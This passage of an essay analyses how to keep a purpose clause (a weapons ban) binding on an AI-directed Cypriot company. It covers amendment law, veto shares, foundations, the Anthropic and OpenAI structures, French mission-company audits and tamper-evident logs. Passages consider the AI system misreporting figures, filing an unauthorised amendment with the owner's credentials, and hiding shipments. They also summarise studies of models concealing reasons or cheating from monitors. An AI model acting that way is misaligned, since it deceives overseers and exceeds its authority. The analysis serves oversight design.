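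Even if the system passes all 500 tests, the founder can be fairly confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.6%, because a system with that rate would still pass them all about one time in twenty (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). With ten such offers a month, a 0.6% failure rate would mean one forbidden contract about every 17 months. This estimate assumes that real offers resemble the invented ones and that the system behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested. The result also applies only to the version she tested, so she would have to run the 500 offers again each time the developer replaced the model.

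## Changing the clause

Tests like these assume that the clause stays in the articles. If the woman who controls the holding company deletes the weapons ban, an AI system that follows the articles perfectly will accept the next weapons contract. How long the clause lasts depends on who can change it, and UK and Cypriot law differ on this more than one would expect.

### Amendment and entrenchment in the UK

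A UK company can alter its articles by special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes. ACCA, the accountants' professional body, notes that judge-made limits on this power still apply. The main limit is that members must vote in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole. Courts developed this rule to protect minority shareholders, so it barely constrains a company that has none.

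Founders can entrench a purpose clause to make it harder to change. Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets the articles set conditions or procedures stricter than a special resolution for changing a specified provision. The articles could require 90% of the votes or the approval of one class of shareholders. They could also require an outsider's consent, an example the law firm Myerson gives in *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*.

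However, entrenchment never prevents the members from changing the provision by unanimous agreement, or a court from altering the articles. The first exception does little harm in a company with forty shareholders, because one refusal blocks the change, but it removes the protection completely in a company with only one. Suppose the software company were registered in the UK, and its articles allowed a change to the weapons ban only after six months' consultation and with the consent of a human rights charity. The holding company could delete the ban and the charity's right of consent on the same afternoon, and the charity might learn of it from the public register.

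The UK government faced this problem with the Scottish National Investment Bank, a public investment bank. An Act of the Scottish Parliament requires that Parliament's agreement for certain changes to the bank's articles, but the bank's members could have used section 22 to override the requirement. *The Scottish National Investment Bank Act 2020 (Consequential Provision) Order 2020* (2020) therefore removes the all-members exception for this one bank. A private founder cannot obtain such an order, so in the UK she has to make sure the company has a second member.

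### Amendment in Cyprus

The holding company can change the Cypriot articles just as easily. Section 12 of the Companies Law, in the translation published by the Cyprus Registrar of Companies (2014), requires only a special resolution. The company must file the resolution within fifteen days and pay a €40 fee (Cyprus Registrar of Companies, *Amending the Memorandum & Articles of Association*). The owner could therefore remove all of Brensing's purpose clauses with one signature and sign the weapons contract before the change appeared on the register.

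The memorandum is better protected. Section 7 of the law allows a company to alter its objects by special resolution, but only for one of seven listed reasons, and the change takes effect only once a court confirms it. The reasons include running the business more efficiently, abandoning one of the objects and adding a business that combines conveniently with the existing one. The UK's earlier rule was weaker because, under *Part I Formation and Registration of Companies; Juridical Status and Membership* (2004), a change of objects needed confirmation only if someone applied to the court.

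If the holding company wanted to delete the words "for civilian use" from the objects, it would probably argue that defence work combines well with the existing business. The court would first check that debenture holders (lenders who hold a formal certificate of the company's debt) and anyone else it considered affected had received proper notice. It would then check that every creditor entitled to object had agreed, or that the company had paid or secured the debt. The court must also consider the interests of members and creditors, but the law does not mention the purpose itself or the people the purpose protects.

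Confirmation is discretionary, so a judge could still refuse it or attach whatever conditions the court thinks fit. But if the only member wants the change and the creditors are safe, probably no one would give the judge a reason to refuse. A research institute that expected a share of next year's profit might persuade the court that the change affected it, and so receive notice. It would not have a creditor's protection unless the company already owed it money. The court procedure is useful mainly because it makes the change public and delays it.

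Section 24 of the Cypriot law allows stronger protection for conditions that a founder puts in the memorandum but could have put in the articles, such as an order to the directors to refuse weapons work. Changing one of these conditions also needs a special resolution and a court. But section 24 does not apply if the memorandum prohibits the change, and section 6 forbids any alteration of the memorandum that the law does not expressly allow. A founder can therefore write a condition that even a unanimous vote cannot remove. British founders once did the same, and ACCA explains that the British section 22 replaced the practice. Cyprus still has the older system and lacks the British exception for a unanimous vote.

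Later legislation has not closed this route. The Cyprus Registrar of Companies' *Law Amending the Companies Law* (2015) introduced the memorandum of general objects, which may also contain "any restrictions or commitments". A 2025 amendment dealt mainly with capital reductions, charges over company property and the restoration of companies to the register, according to the law firm Chrysostomides's *Cyprus Corporate Law Update* (2025).

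The table compares what the holding company, as the only member, would have to do to remove the weapons ban.

| Position of the ban | Steps needed to remove it | Who else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| UK articles, not entrenched | Special resolution | Nobody |
| UK articles, entrenched | Agreement of the only member | Nobody |
| Cypriot articles | Special resolution | Nobody |
| Cypriot memorandum, as part of the objects | Special resolution and court confirmation | The court, and creditors until the company has paid or secured them |
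| Cypriot memorandum, as a separate condition | Special resolution and court confirmation | The court, and creditors until the company has paid or secured them |
| Cypriot memorandum, as a condition declared unalterable | No ordinary procedure | Not applicable |

Only a ban written into the objects can affect a buyer, but it can be removed if a court confirms the change. A separate condition can be permanent. The founder can use both by limiting the objects to civilian software and adding an unalterable condition that forbids the directors to accept weapons work. The condition would remain even if a court later allowed wider objects. She should check the wording with a Cypriot lawyer, because a memorandum that sets out its own, easier amendment procedure could remove the need for court confirmation.

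### Whether Brensing's procedure would make a change invalid

Suppose the holding company skips the public justification, consultation and external review that Brensing asks for, and passes a resolution deleting the weapons ban. If that procedure appears only in the articles, the deletion is probably valid in Cyprus. Section 12 gives the company a statutory power to alter its articles by special resolution, and a rule in the articles cannot take that power away. Even if a court disagreed, the holding company could pass one resolution deleting the procedure and then another deleting the ban.

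In the UK, Brensing's procedure would count as entrenchment because it is stricter than a special resolution. If the company had two members and one objected, an amendment that skipped the consultation should be invalid. In the structure he proposes, the holding company is the only member, so the amendment would stand. Under that structure, his procedure can embarrass the owner in either country but cannot stop her from changing the clause.

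The risk of embarrassment may be enough to stop a well-known company that sells to the public from removing the clause. Brensing's owner has a project to defend, and a journalist who compared the two versions of the articles could seriously damage it. But an owner is most likely to remove the clause after ceasing to care about the project, or after receiving an offer large enough to outweigh the criticism.

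Brensing also mentions "potential legal costs", and a founder can create some by contract. If the company promised a donor that it would keep the weapons ban for ten years and then deleted it, the donor could claim compensation, but the new articles would still be valid. A promise by the holding company about how it will vote is better. In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), the House of Lords held that a company cannot bind itself not to use its statutory power to change its constitution, but that shareholders may agree among themselves how they will vote. If Cypriot courts followed that decision and extended it to an agreement with an outsider, a charity that held such an agreement could ask a judge to stop the vote, provided it found out in time.

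The simplest repair is to use the memorandum, because section 12 makes the power to change the articles subject to the memorandum's conditions. One sentence there could make any change to the purpose clauses invalid until a named reviewer has approved it in writing, which would make Brensing's external review a condition of validity. A second sentence could declare the first unalterable. The detailed clauses could stay in the articles, where the founder can correct them with the reviewer's approval and without going to court.

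The AI system has no vote under these rules, but it may still influence the result. The woman who decides whether to keep the ban relies on the system's reports, and it could tell her, truthfully or not, that the ban costs the company €400,000 a year. She should get the figures for such a decision from someone else. She also has to deny the system access to the holding company's electronic signature and its login for the registrar's filing system. With both, the system might pass and file the amendment itself. The resolution would be unauthorised and she could challenge it, but the register would meanwhile show articles without the ban.

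### When the owner changes

So far the same woman has owned the company. *Incorporating Purpose* (Segrestin, Levillain and Hatchuel, 2025) concentrates on what happens when a company changes hands. It describes ordinary company law as asymmetrical, because the law allows a company to pursue social aims but does not protect those aims if the shareholders change their minds or sell. Shares are freely transferable in most large companies, so the founders cannot know who the future shareholders will be. Those shareholders can dismiss the directors, cut their pay, sue them or vote for a different policy.

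Segrestin and colleagues use the example of a debate in California between 2008 and 2010. Founders of clean-technology companies feared that later investors would attack their environmental aims as a breach of the directors' duties. The first proposal would have let directors consider the interests of many groups. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it, arguing that directors who may serve anyone can justify everything. California then created a company form in which the founders write their own purpose into the company's constitution, and changing it requires two thirds of the shareholders' votes. Segrestin and colleagues prefer this solution. The purpose survives a change of shareholders unless the new ones win that vote, which they must do in public. Directors who follow the purpose also have a defence if shareholders sue.

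The argument is persuasive for companies with many shareholders, where a buyer may acquire 60% of the shares and still lack the votes to change the purpose. It is much weaker for a company with one owner. Suppose the woman sells the holding company to a defence group for €3 million. The holding company still owns every share in the software company, but the new owner appoints its own managers to run it, and they delete the ban for €40. Requiring two thirds, nine tenths or all of the votes makes no difference when one shareholder has them all, so publicity is the only part of the Californian protection that still works.

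Segrestin and colleagues recognise that a purpose also needs suitable governance, and that companies can build much of that governance themselves under existing law. For an AI-directed company with a single owner, this means giving somebody else a say in any change to the clause.

### Veto shares and foundations

A veto share, also called a golden share, lets its holder block certain changes but carries little or no claim on profits. An independent charity could hold one in the Cyprus company. For example, the holding company could have 100 shares with one vote each, and the charity's share could carry 50 votes on any resolution to change the purpose. The holding company would then have 100 of the 150 votes, or 67%, which is less than the three quarters it needs. English courts accepted extra votes of this kind in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), and Cypriot courts would probably follow them. In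 the UK, the charity's share would also repair the entrenchment clause, because "all the members" would include the charity.

The extra votes are not enough on their own. If the holding company issued itself another 1,000 shares, it would have 1,100 of the 1,150 votes and could outvote the charity. It could also sell the software, the customer contracts and the AI system's accounts to a new company with no ban in its articles. The charity's veto therefore has to cover new shares, a sale of the business, a merger, dissolution and a move to another country. It should also cover a sale of the holding company, but extending it that far requires a promise from the woman or a second veto share in the holding company.

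Companies run by people already use this device. The German search engine Ecosia adopted it in 2018. Its managers hold the votes on ordinary business, and a foundation that promotes this kind of ownership holds a 1% share that lets it block a sale of the company. Such a foundation has little to do in a normal year, which keeps its costs low but may also make it inattentive. In an AI-directed company, it would need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a harmless-looking amendment would permit a prohibited business. The holder also should not depend on money from the clause it guards. A charity that received half of the profit would protect the profit split but might give up the weapons ban in exchange for a larger share of the profit.

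Foundation ownership goes further by removing the private owner. A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it. Industrial foundations control several large European companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares, but a separate body holds nearly all the votes, so the people who control the company do not receive the dividends. Segrestin and colleagues count companies with shareholder foundations among the forerunners of today's purpose-driven company forms.

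If a foundation replaced the woman as the software company's ultimate owner, a defence group could no longer buy control. But people still run foundations, and they can be forceful owners. In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced much of Novo Nordisk's board after a mainly commercial dispute about how quickly the company should change course. A founder who wants a foundation to protect her clause has to put it in the foundation's own charter as well, or the trustees could vote to delete it from the company's articles.

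### The German company with locked assets

German campaigners and academics have proposed a separate legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. Its members would have votes but no claim on the company's profits or accumulated value, and a member who left would get back only what they had paid in. The company could still pay salaries and interest. Under the academics' draft, the members could not abolish this asset lock, even unanimously. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to introduce the form, but founders cannot register such a company until parliament passes a statute.

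Supporters want an alternative to foundations that small firms can afford. Some German company lawyers object that a permanent lock lets one generation bind all later ones, and that managers may become careless if no owner gains from supervising them. The second objection is serious for an AI-directed company, because under Brensing's rules the holding company already receives no dividend for supervising the AI system.

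The proposed lock applies only to the company's money, so members could still change its line of business by an ordinary amendment. The lock would make Brensing's ban on payments to the owner more durable, since she could no longer delete the rule and take the reserves. It would not protect the weapons ban, because a company with locked assets could still supply weapons makers as long as it kept the proceeds.

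### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic uses a related device. It is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company that must balance profit with a stated public benefit. It issued a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These shares let the trustees elect a number of directors that grows over time to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

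Choosing directors gives the trustees more influence than a veto share would, because directors take part in every important decision, not just amendments. It is also less direct, because the trustees would have to act through those directors if the shareholders wanted to change the company's purpose.

Anthropic published the main terms of its trust arrangement in 2023. The trustees can make most changes to it by agreement with the board or the other shareholders. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change it without the trustees. The required majority rises in stages as the trust gains power, because Anthropic wanted early mistakes to be easier to correct and expected the stakes to be higher later. The 2023 description does not state the percentages, which matter a great deal because, if five investors together held enough votes, they could agree to end the trustees'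 power.

A rising threshold would suit an AI-directed company. The founder could make her clauses fairly easy to change in the first two years, while she is still finding faults like those in the profit clause, and much harder afterwards. Because the company has only one shareholder, she would have to set the threshold in something other than votes. For example, a change might need the consent of one outside reviewer at first and of three later.

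### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's history shows what can happen to an organisation's purpose when the money at stake grows very large. Segrestin and colleagues name OpenAI as a company that needed a legal framework able to protect its original aims. But people direct OpenAI, even though it develops AI systems, so its history gives no evidence about whether an AI system would respect a purpose clause.

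OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate committed it to AI research for the public benefit and stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

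In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The nonprofit had full legal control throughout, but in practice it could not use it against the people and the investor on whom the business depended. A holding company could be in the same position if its only income came from an AI system that it ought to suspend.

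In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets in their states, examined the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

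The attorneys general did not oppose this version, but they set conditions. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The company has the same mission as the foundation, and on questions of safety and security its directors must consider only that mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can require the company to take precautions, including stopping the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

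OpenAI's defenders can point out that the mission survived, that the foundation still chooses the board, and that its stake, worth many billions, gives it far more to spend on charitable work. Critics reply that OpenAI removed the profit cap, which was one of the main things that distinguished it from an ordinary company. Both are right about the facts. OpenAI changed its stated purpose little but completely changed the rule about who receives the profit, which is a reason for a founder to protect the financial rules as firmly as the statement of purpose.

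The conditions also came from outside the company, from the attorneys general, who could bargain because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. The Cyprus software company is an ordinary private company, so no public official would have comparable grounds to examine an amendment to its articles. If its founder wants an outsider to have such power, she has to create the position herself.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued over the same change. He filed in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He claimed that Altman and others had obtained his money by promising that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure and wanted to control it, and that he was suing to slow down a competitor of his own AI company. In March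 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. In January 2026, she ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury to hear the case.

Much of that dispute concerned e-mails and conversations from OpenAI's first years. Musk had no written right to approve changes to the structure, so he had to argue about what the founders had promised him. A donor to an AI-directed company could avoid this by asking for a consent right in the memorandum before donating. The founder might reasonably hesitate, because a donor who later became a rival could use the veto to harm the company.

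### When the purpose was a mistake

All these devices make a bad clause as hard to change as a good one. Under Brensing's profit clause, a company would finance campaigns for the potential recognition of artificial entities. If such recognition later proved dangerous, a company with an unalterable clause would have to keep funding the campaigns. Even a sensible purpose can become outdated. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio and turned to birth defects in 1958, after vaccines had largely succeeded. If its purpose had been unalterable, it would have had little left to do with its money and staff.

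The British rule that members can always change the articles by unanimous agreement reflects this concern. Parliament saw no reason to hold members to an old decision if everyone with a stake agreed to change it. That reasoning fits clauses that protect members from one another. But the weapons ban protects outsiders who have no vote, so the members' agreement does not show that changing it is harmless.

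An absolute lock is rarely necessary. A reviewer with the power to consent can approve a change that the founder would have wanted and refuse one that is only more profitable. The difficulty is then choosing the reviewer, who may be lazy, mistaken or open to persuasion by the AI system's own arguments. Two reviewers appointed by different organisations would be harder to persuade, but they might block a necessary correction. The lock could also expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless the reviewers renewed it. A mistake could then not last for ever, but an owner who wanted to change the clause could wait for the lock to expire.

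The company can also make it easier to tighten a prohibition than to loosen it. Tightening is usually less dangerous, and in an AI-directed company it may be urgent. If the AI system discovers that it can supply weapons makers through a dealer, the holding company needs to close that gap the same day. The memorandum could therefore let the holding company add restrictions at once, but require the reviewer's consent and a three-month delay before it removes any. Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, replacing a general ban on weapons work with a list of 200 prohibited customers adds detail but may allow work that the ban prohibited. The slower procedure should apply in doubtful cases, because the holding company can suspend the AI system while it waits.

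## Reporting and outside audit

An owner who cannot delete a purpose clause may still be able to ignore it for years if nobody finds out. Brensing's reporting, logging and audit duties should make that harder. Their effect depends on who receives the information and what the recipients can do with it.

### What a report is for

A report can give evidence to someone who has the right to sue. That person needs specific facts, such as the customer's name and the date of the contract, and needs them early enough to act. Suppose the Cyprus company signs the weapons contract on 5 January. A report on the first quarter might not appear until the end of April, by which time the company has probably delivered the software. The report could still support a claim about the breach, but it would come too late to stop the sale.

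A report can also inform the public. To act on it, readers need to be able to understand it, compare it with last year's, and withhold something from the company, such as their custom or labour.

Having to report makes the company keep records, even if nobody reads the report. To state in December how much it spent on AI governance, the company has to record each payment at the time. But the records are reliable only if someone checks them against evidence the company does not control, such as bank statements or the customer's copy of a contract.

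These uses can conflict. A claimant wants names and dates, but a public report that listed every customer would reveal trade secrets and perhaps personal data. The company could publish totals and give the details to an auditor, which would make the choice of auditor more important.

### The French société à mission

France combines a written purpose with internal and external checks. A 2019 law, the loi PACTE, created the *société à mission* (company with a mission), a status that any company can adopt. A company's members can adopt or change the mission only by a two-thirds vote.

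Segrestin and colleagues explain that the articles must contain a *raison d'être*, the principles the company adopts and intends to spend resources on, and at least one social or environmental objective. The food company Danone's *raison d'être* is "bringing health through food to as many people as possible". Its objectives include healthier products and protecting the water cycle.

The articles must also set up a mission committee that is separate from the board and includes at least one employee. Its only task is to monitor the mission. It can carry out any check it considers appropriate and see any document it needs, and it reports every year to the meeting that approves the accounts. A company with fewer than fifty permanent employees can instead appoint a single mission officer, who may be an employee.

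The company chooses the committee's members, and the law gives little guidance on who they should be. Segrestin and colleagues ask whether a committee of only insiders or shareholders would be acceptable. Members of a working group at Orée (2026), a French environmental association, raised similar doubts about appointments. Most companies appointed committee members for one or two years, with two working sessions a year. Some in the group wondered whether outsiders could understand a company well enough in that time to give an opinion on it.

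An accredited independent auditor then checks, at least every two years, whether the company has pursued its objectives. The Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Portrait des sociétés à mission* (2021) gives an interval of three years for companies with fewer than fifty staff. The company must keep the auditor's opinion on its website for at least five years.

If the auditor concludes that the company has not met an objective, any party can ask a court to order the company to remove every mention of the status from its publications. The order does not fine the company, stop it from trading or delete the purpose from its articles.

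The number of companies with this status rose from 605 at the end of 2021 to 1,961 at the end of 2024, according to Boursorama's *Les entreprises à mission sont 2.000, un nombre doublé en deux ans*. Small and medium-sized firms made up 81% of them.

### What French companies publish

Many of these companies have not published the audit opinion that the law requires. The largest count, in *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission* by the French consultancy and newsletter La Machine à sens, covered 537 companies that had changed their articles between late 2019 and May 2022. Only 24% had put an audit opinion on their website, and the figure was 13% for companies that had a mission from the start. Boursorama's *Le profit... mais pas que* dates the count to April 2024, so some of the smaller companies may not yet have been due for an audit. That could explain some of the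 missing opinions, but probably not all of them.

In a study of 50 companies, KPMG (2023) found a better but still poor result, with 56% of the reports it examined lacking the auditor's opinion. Yet nearly all the companies had appointed a mission committee, including small ones that were not required to. Companies seem more willing to set up a committee than to publish an outside auditor's opinion.

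La Machine à sens found that 78% of the published opinions it located were positive. About 28 of the roughly 129 companies with a published opinion therefore received a less than positive one. The published summary does not separate adverse opinions from milder reservations, so the adverse share could be anywhere up to 22%. It may well be higher among companies that did not publish, and no public authority monitors whether companies comply.

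A positive opinion also doesn't guarantee that a company attained its objectives. Citeo, which organises the recycling of household packaging, published an opinion on its five objectives for 2025 (Citeo, 2026). The auditor marked the fifth as not attained, "with circumstances", but still concluded that the company had respected it. This may be reasonable, since a company can work hard towards a target and miss it because of events outside its control. But the auditor reached the conclusion using a decision tree from the Communauté des Entreprises à Mission, an association whose members include the companies being audited.

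The checking is also limited. In Waterair's *Rapport de l’organisme tiers indépendant sur l’exécution des objectifs sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), the accredited auditor gave "moderate assurance", which is less than an auditor normally gives on annual accounts. This assurance covered only historical information for 2023 and 2024.

La Machine à sens points out that the auditor checks what exists and does not assess the mission's ambition, while the court registrar checks only that the articles contain the required parts. A company can therefore avoid a bad audit opinion by choosing easy objectives. This matters less for a ban on weapons work, which the company either keeps or breaks.

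An outside audit can catch problems that insiders miss or prefer to overlook. When Aupeam (2025) audited the French chain OKKO Hotels, it found that the mission committee had reported on the wrong objective. The committee reported on promoting carbon neutrality, but the articles commit the company to encouraging everyone to adopt a way of life with as neutral an environmental impact as possible, becoming positive over time. Aupeam gave its opinion on the objective as worded in the articles. An AI system that works from a summary of the company's purpose clause could make the same mistake, and an auditor who starts from the registered text would find it.

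### Reports from US benefit corporations

US benefit corporations have to report, but in most cases nobody outside the company checks their reports. Under the model statute that many states followed, the company assesses its overall social and environmental performance against a third party's standard, sends the result to its shareholders every year and posts it online. Segrestin and colleagues stress that this self-assessment is not externally audited. If the company has also adopted a specific purpose, reporting on that purpose is discretionary, so a company that promised not to supply weapons makers could publish a complete report on its energy use and staff benefits without mentioning weapons.

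J. Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, made the first substantial count in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015). He searched for reports from companies that adopted the new form in its first years and found a compliance rate below 10%. Many of these companies were small and new, and some may not have known about the duty to report. The search also could not distinguish companies that wrote no report from those that sent one to shareholders but never posted it. In both cases the public had no report to read, which is bad for anyone who relies on public reporting.

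A company that fails to report usually faces little penalty. The model statute lets shareholders and directors go to court to demand the missing report, but it imposes no automatic fine. Delaware requires even less. The company must send stockholders a statement every two years, but it need not publish the statement unless its own documents require it. If the Cyprus company were a Delaware one, the holding company would in effect be reporting to itself.

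Minnesota is stricter, because a public benefit corporation must file its report with the state every year, and the state revokes its status if it doesn't. Nobody has to sue to enforce this, because an official can see from the register that a report is missing. But the rule guarantees only that a report exists, and a company that no longer values the status can give it up.

The evidence from France and the US concerns companies run by people, most of whom chose the status and presumably thought well of it, yet many of these companies did not publish what they were required to. An AI system should be less likely to miss a deadline, since software can produce a report every quarter at almost no cost. For an AI-directed company, the harder problem is making sure the report is accurate and complete.

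### Who writes the report and who checks it

Brensing does not say who would write the quarterly reports. In a company with hardly any employees, the AI system would probably write them, and so would be describing its own conduct. This gives some reason for concern, since one model in the vending simulations made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. The system might also leave something out by mistake, as Luna did when it lost track of its own attendance policy.

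It would be safer to take the figures directly from the bank's records and the software that holds the company's electronic signature. The woman who controls the holding company could then add an explanation and sign the report, which would give readers a named person to question. She would not be neutral, though, because the report might reveal a weapons contract she had quietly allowed or a fee the company had paid her holding company.

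The French mission committee includes an employee, who may know things that management would rather not report. An AI-directed company may have no such person. Brensing provides a formal channel for complaints, but in a company without staff, the complaints would have to come from customers and suppliers, who see only their own dealings with it. The outside auditor therefore has to find more of the problems itself than it would in an ordinary company.

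Brensing asks for independent auditors with expertise in AI governance. He does not say who appoints or pays them, so by default the holding company would choose them and the operating company would pay them. An auditor who earns €20,000 a year from the job and hopes to keep it has a reason to accept a generous reading of the clauses. French companies also choose and pay their own auditors, but those auditors at least have an accreditation they could lose.

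The founder could let an outsider, such as the reviewer who must consent to changes to the purpose clauses, choose the auditor. The auditor could serve a single five-year term for a fee that the company deposits in advance. An auditor who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the owner. However, the company would be stuck with a poor auditor for longer, and a new company might struggle to fund the deposit.

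The auditor's task also varies with the clause. Checking the profit split mostly means checking the accounts, if the articles define how to calculate profit. To check the weapons ban, the auditor has to find any forbidden contract among thousands. If the company signs 24,000 contracts a year and 12 of them break the ban, an auditor who reads 200 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

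The odds improve greatly if the auditor knows which contracts to sample. Suppose all 12 are among the 1,200 contracts with new customers. An auditor who samples 200 contracts from that group has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. But this requires a reliable list of new customers, which should come from the bank or the signature software because the AI system might have recorded a weapons maker as a branch of an existing customer.

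### What a secure log proves

A cryptographically secured log of the kind Brensing wants usually gives each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's hash.

This does not stop a person who controls the whole log, because they can alter an entry and recompute all the codes that follow. The company should therefore send the latest code to the auditor every day. The auditor can later check whether the log still produces the same code. Sharing the code discloses no usable customer data.

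The hashes also cannot show that an entry is missing if it was never made. If the AI system agrees to a sale by e-mail and does not log it, every hash will still match. To find the omission, the auditor has to compare the log with the mail server and the bank account. The company can make this easier by having the mail, payment and signature software write its own log entries, which the AI system cannot suppress.

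Even a complete and unaltered log cannot prove why an AI system made a decision. Suppose that at 10:42 on 5 January the system logs that it accepted the image-recognition contract because the customer would use the software for civilian border monitoring. The log proves that the system gave this explanation at that time, but not that the explanation was true. The system may have accepted the contract because it was worth €400,000 and still logged the same explanation.

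*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, shows that this is a practical problem. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

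The researchers also trained models on tasks where a trick earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the trick more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A company's AI system could similarly learn to accept certain customers because they are profitable, while still giving respectable reasons for accepting them.

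Another experiment produced much lower figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. A model that argues for "yes" both times has contradicted itself, so at least one of its explanations did not come from a sound comparison. The researchers put the rate of such unfaithful answers at 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

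The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions across all their pairs of questions. No single percentage describes how far an auditor can trust a logged reason. The models tested are old, and their successors may do better or worse.

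Logged reasoning still has some value. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to hide their intentions when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning. An AI system can accept a single contract without writing much down. But if it planned over several months to supply weapons makers through dealers, it would probably have to work out parts of the plan in writing, where an auditor could find them.

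The holding company should be careful about retraining the system every time a bad reason appears in its log, because the system might stop recording such reasons and still make the same contracts. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it partly learned to hide the intention and continued cheating.

The auditor can learn more by running the decision again with one fact in the logged offer changed and comparing the results. For example, the system might accept the €400,000 contract in 48 of 50 runs, but in only 6 of 50 when the price is €40,000. The price then clearly influenced the decision, even if border monitoring is the only reason recorded. The test requires the same version of the model, with the instructions and stored notes it had at the time. The company would have to keep copies of the instructions and notes,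 and get the developer to agree to keep the old model available until the audit is over.

Brensing expects his logs to prevent autonomy from creating opacity and to make every significant action reviewable. The logs could come close to this for actions if the auditor can compare them with outside records, but they are much less reliable as a record of the reasons for those actions. Elsewhere in the paper, Brensing more accurately lists the sufficiency of current audit and transparency mechanisms as an open research question.

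### Reporting that relies on reputation

Some people defend reporting even where a bad result carries no penalty. An editorial on sociétés à mission by Institut Veblen, a French economic think tank, summarises one version of the argument. At best, a demanding mission creates a gap between what a company does and what it has promised, so the company has to learn, and sometimes admit that it has not succeeded yet. If a company could lose its status for admitting this, its managers would have a good reason to choose easier objectives or describe the results more favourably.

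Some evidence suggests that a public commitment changes behaviour. The Communauté des Entreprises à Mission reported in 2024 that 55% of the companies it consulted had given up certain products, services, customers or suppliers because of their status, according to Boursorama. Purpose clauses are meant to have this effect. However, the companies reported this themselves to an association that promotes the status, and nobody checked how much business they had given up.

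Companies also believe that reputation matters. RSE Magazine's *RSE : seules 10% des entreprises mesurent leurs retombées économiques* reports on a 2026 survey of 174 French professionals, 88% of whom thought that social responsibility work avoids or reduces reputational costs. But only about a tenth of companies measure the economic effects of this work, so the survey mostly shows what people in the field believe.

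Brensing uses game theory to describe his structure, which he says turns a relationship in which one side knows far more than the other into a repeated game with observable actions and enforceable commitments. Players in a repeated game may cooperate because each can punish the other later. A report can have this effect only if its readers can punish the company.

The Cyprus company has few such readers. It sells software to other businesses, which care about price and quality and may never look at the report. It has no consumer brand that bad press could damage. It has hardly any staff who could leave in protest, and its only shareholder already knows what the report contains. If the weapons contract became public and two customers worth €30,000 a year each left, the contract would still bring in more than six years of lost revenue from both. The owner could also close the company and start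 another under a new name, and few customers would connect the two.

Even a recognised label does not solve this. La Machine à sens cites a 2022 survey in which 39% of French people had heard of the société à mission and only 17% knew well what it was. Public pressure also doesn't seem to have made most companies with the status publish their audit opinions. The number of these companies kept growing after the 2024 count showed how few did.

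It helps if the founder chooses readers who have some power over the company. The developer that supplies the AI model has its own reputation to protect and can cut off access within minutes. An insurer can raise the premium, and a bank can refuse to renew a loan. Each could require the audit opinion as a condition of its contract. But they also earn money from the company, and a developer with thousands of business customers is unlikely to read a forty-page report from one of them. The articles should therefore require the auditor to send these parties any adverse finding on a single page, without passing it through the AI system or the owner first.

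## Who can enforce the clause, and with what remedy

An adverse audit finding has consequences for a company only when somebody acts on it. A bank or a model developer can act under its own contract with the company. To enforce the purpose clause itself, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court. In the Cyprus company, almost nobody except the holding company has standing.

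### Who could sue over the weapons contract

Suppose the AI system signs the €400,000 weapons contract on 5 January, in breach of the articles. The monitoring software alerts the holding company the next morning, but the contract is profitable and the holding company lets it continue. The auditor finds the breach in June.

In law, the holding company has wronged the operating company by letting it act against its own articles. Under *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), an English decision that also guides Cypriot courts, the company that suffered the wrong is normally the proper claimant. But a company's directors decide whether it sues, and the operating company's only director is the holding company, which would have to authorise a claim against itself.

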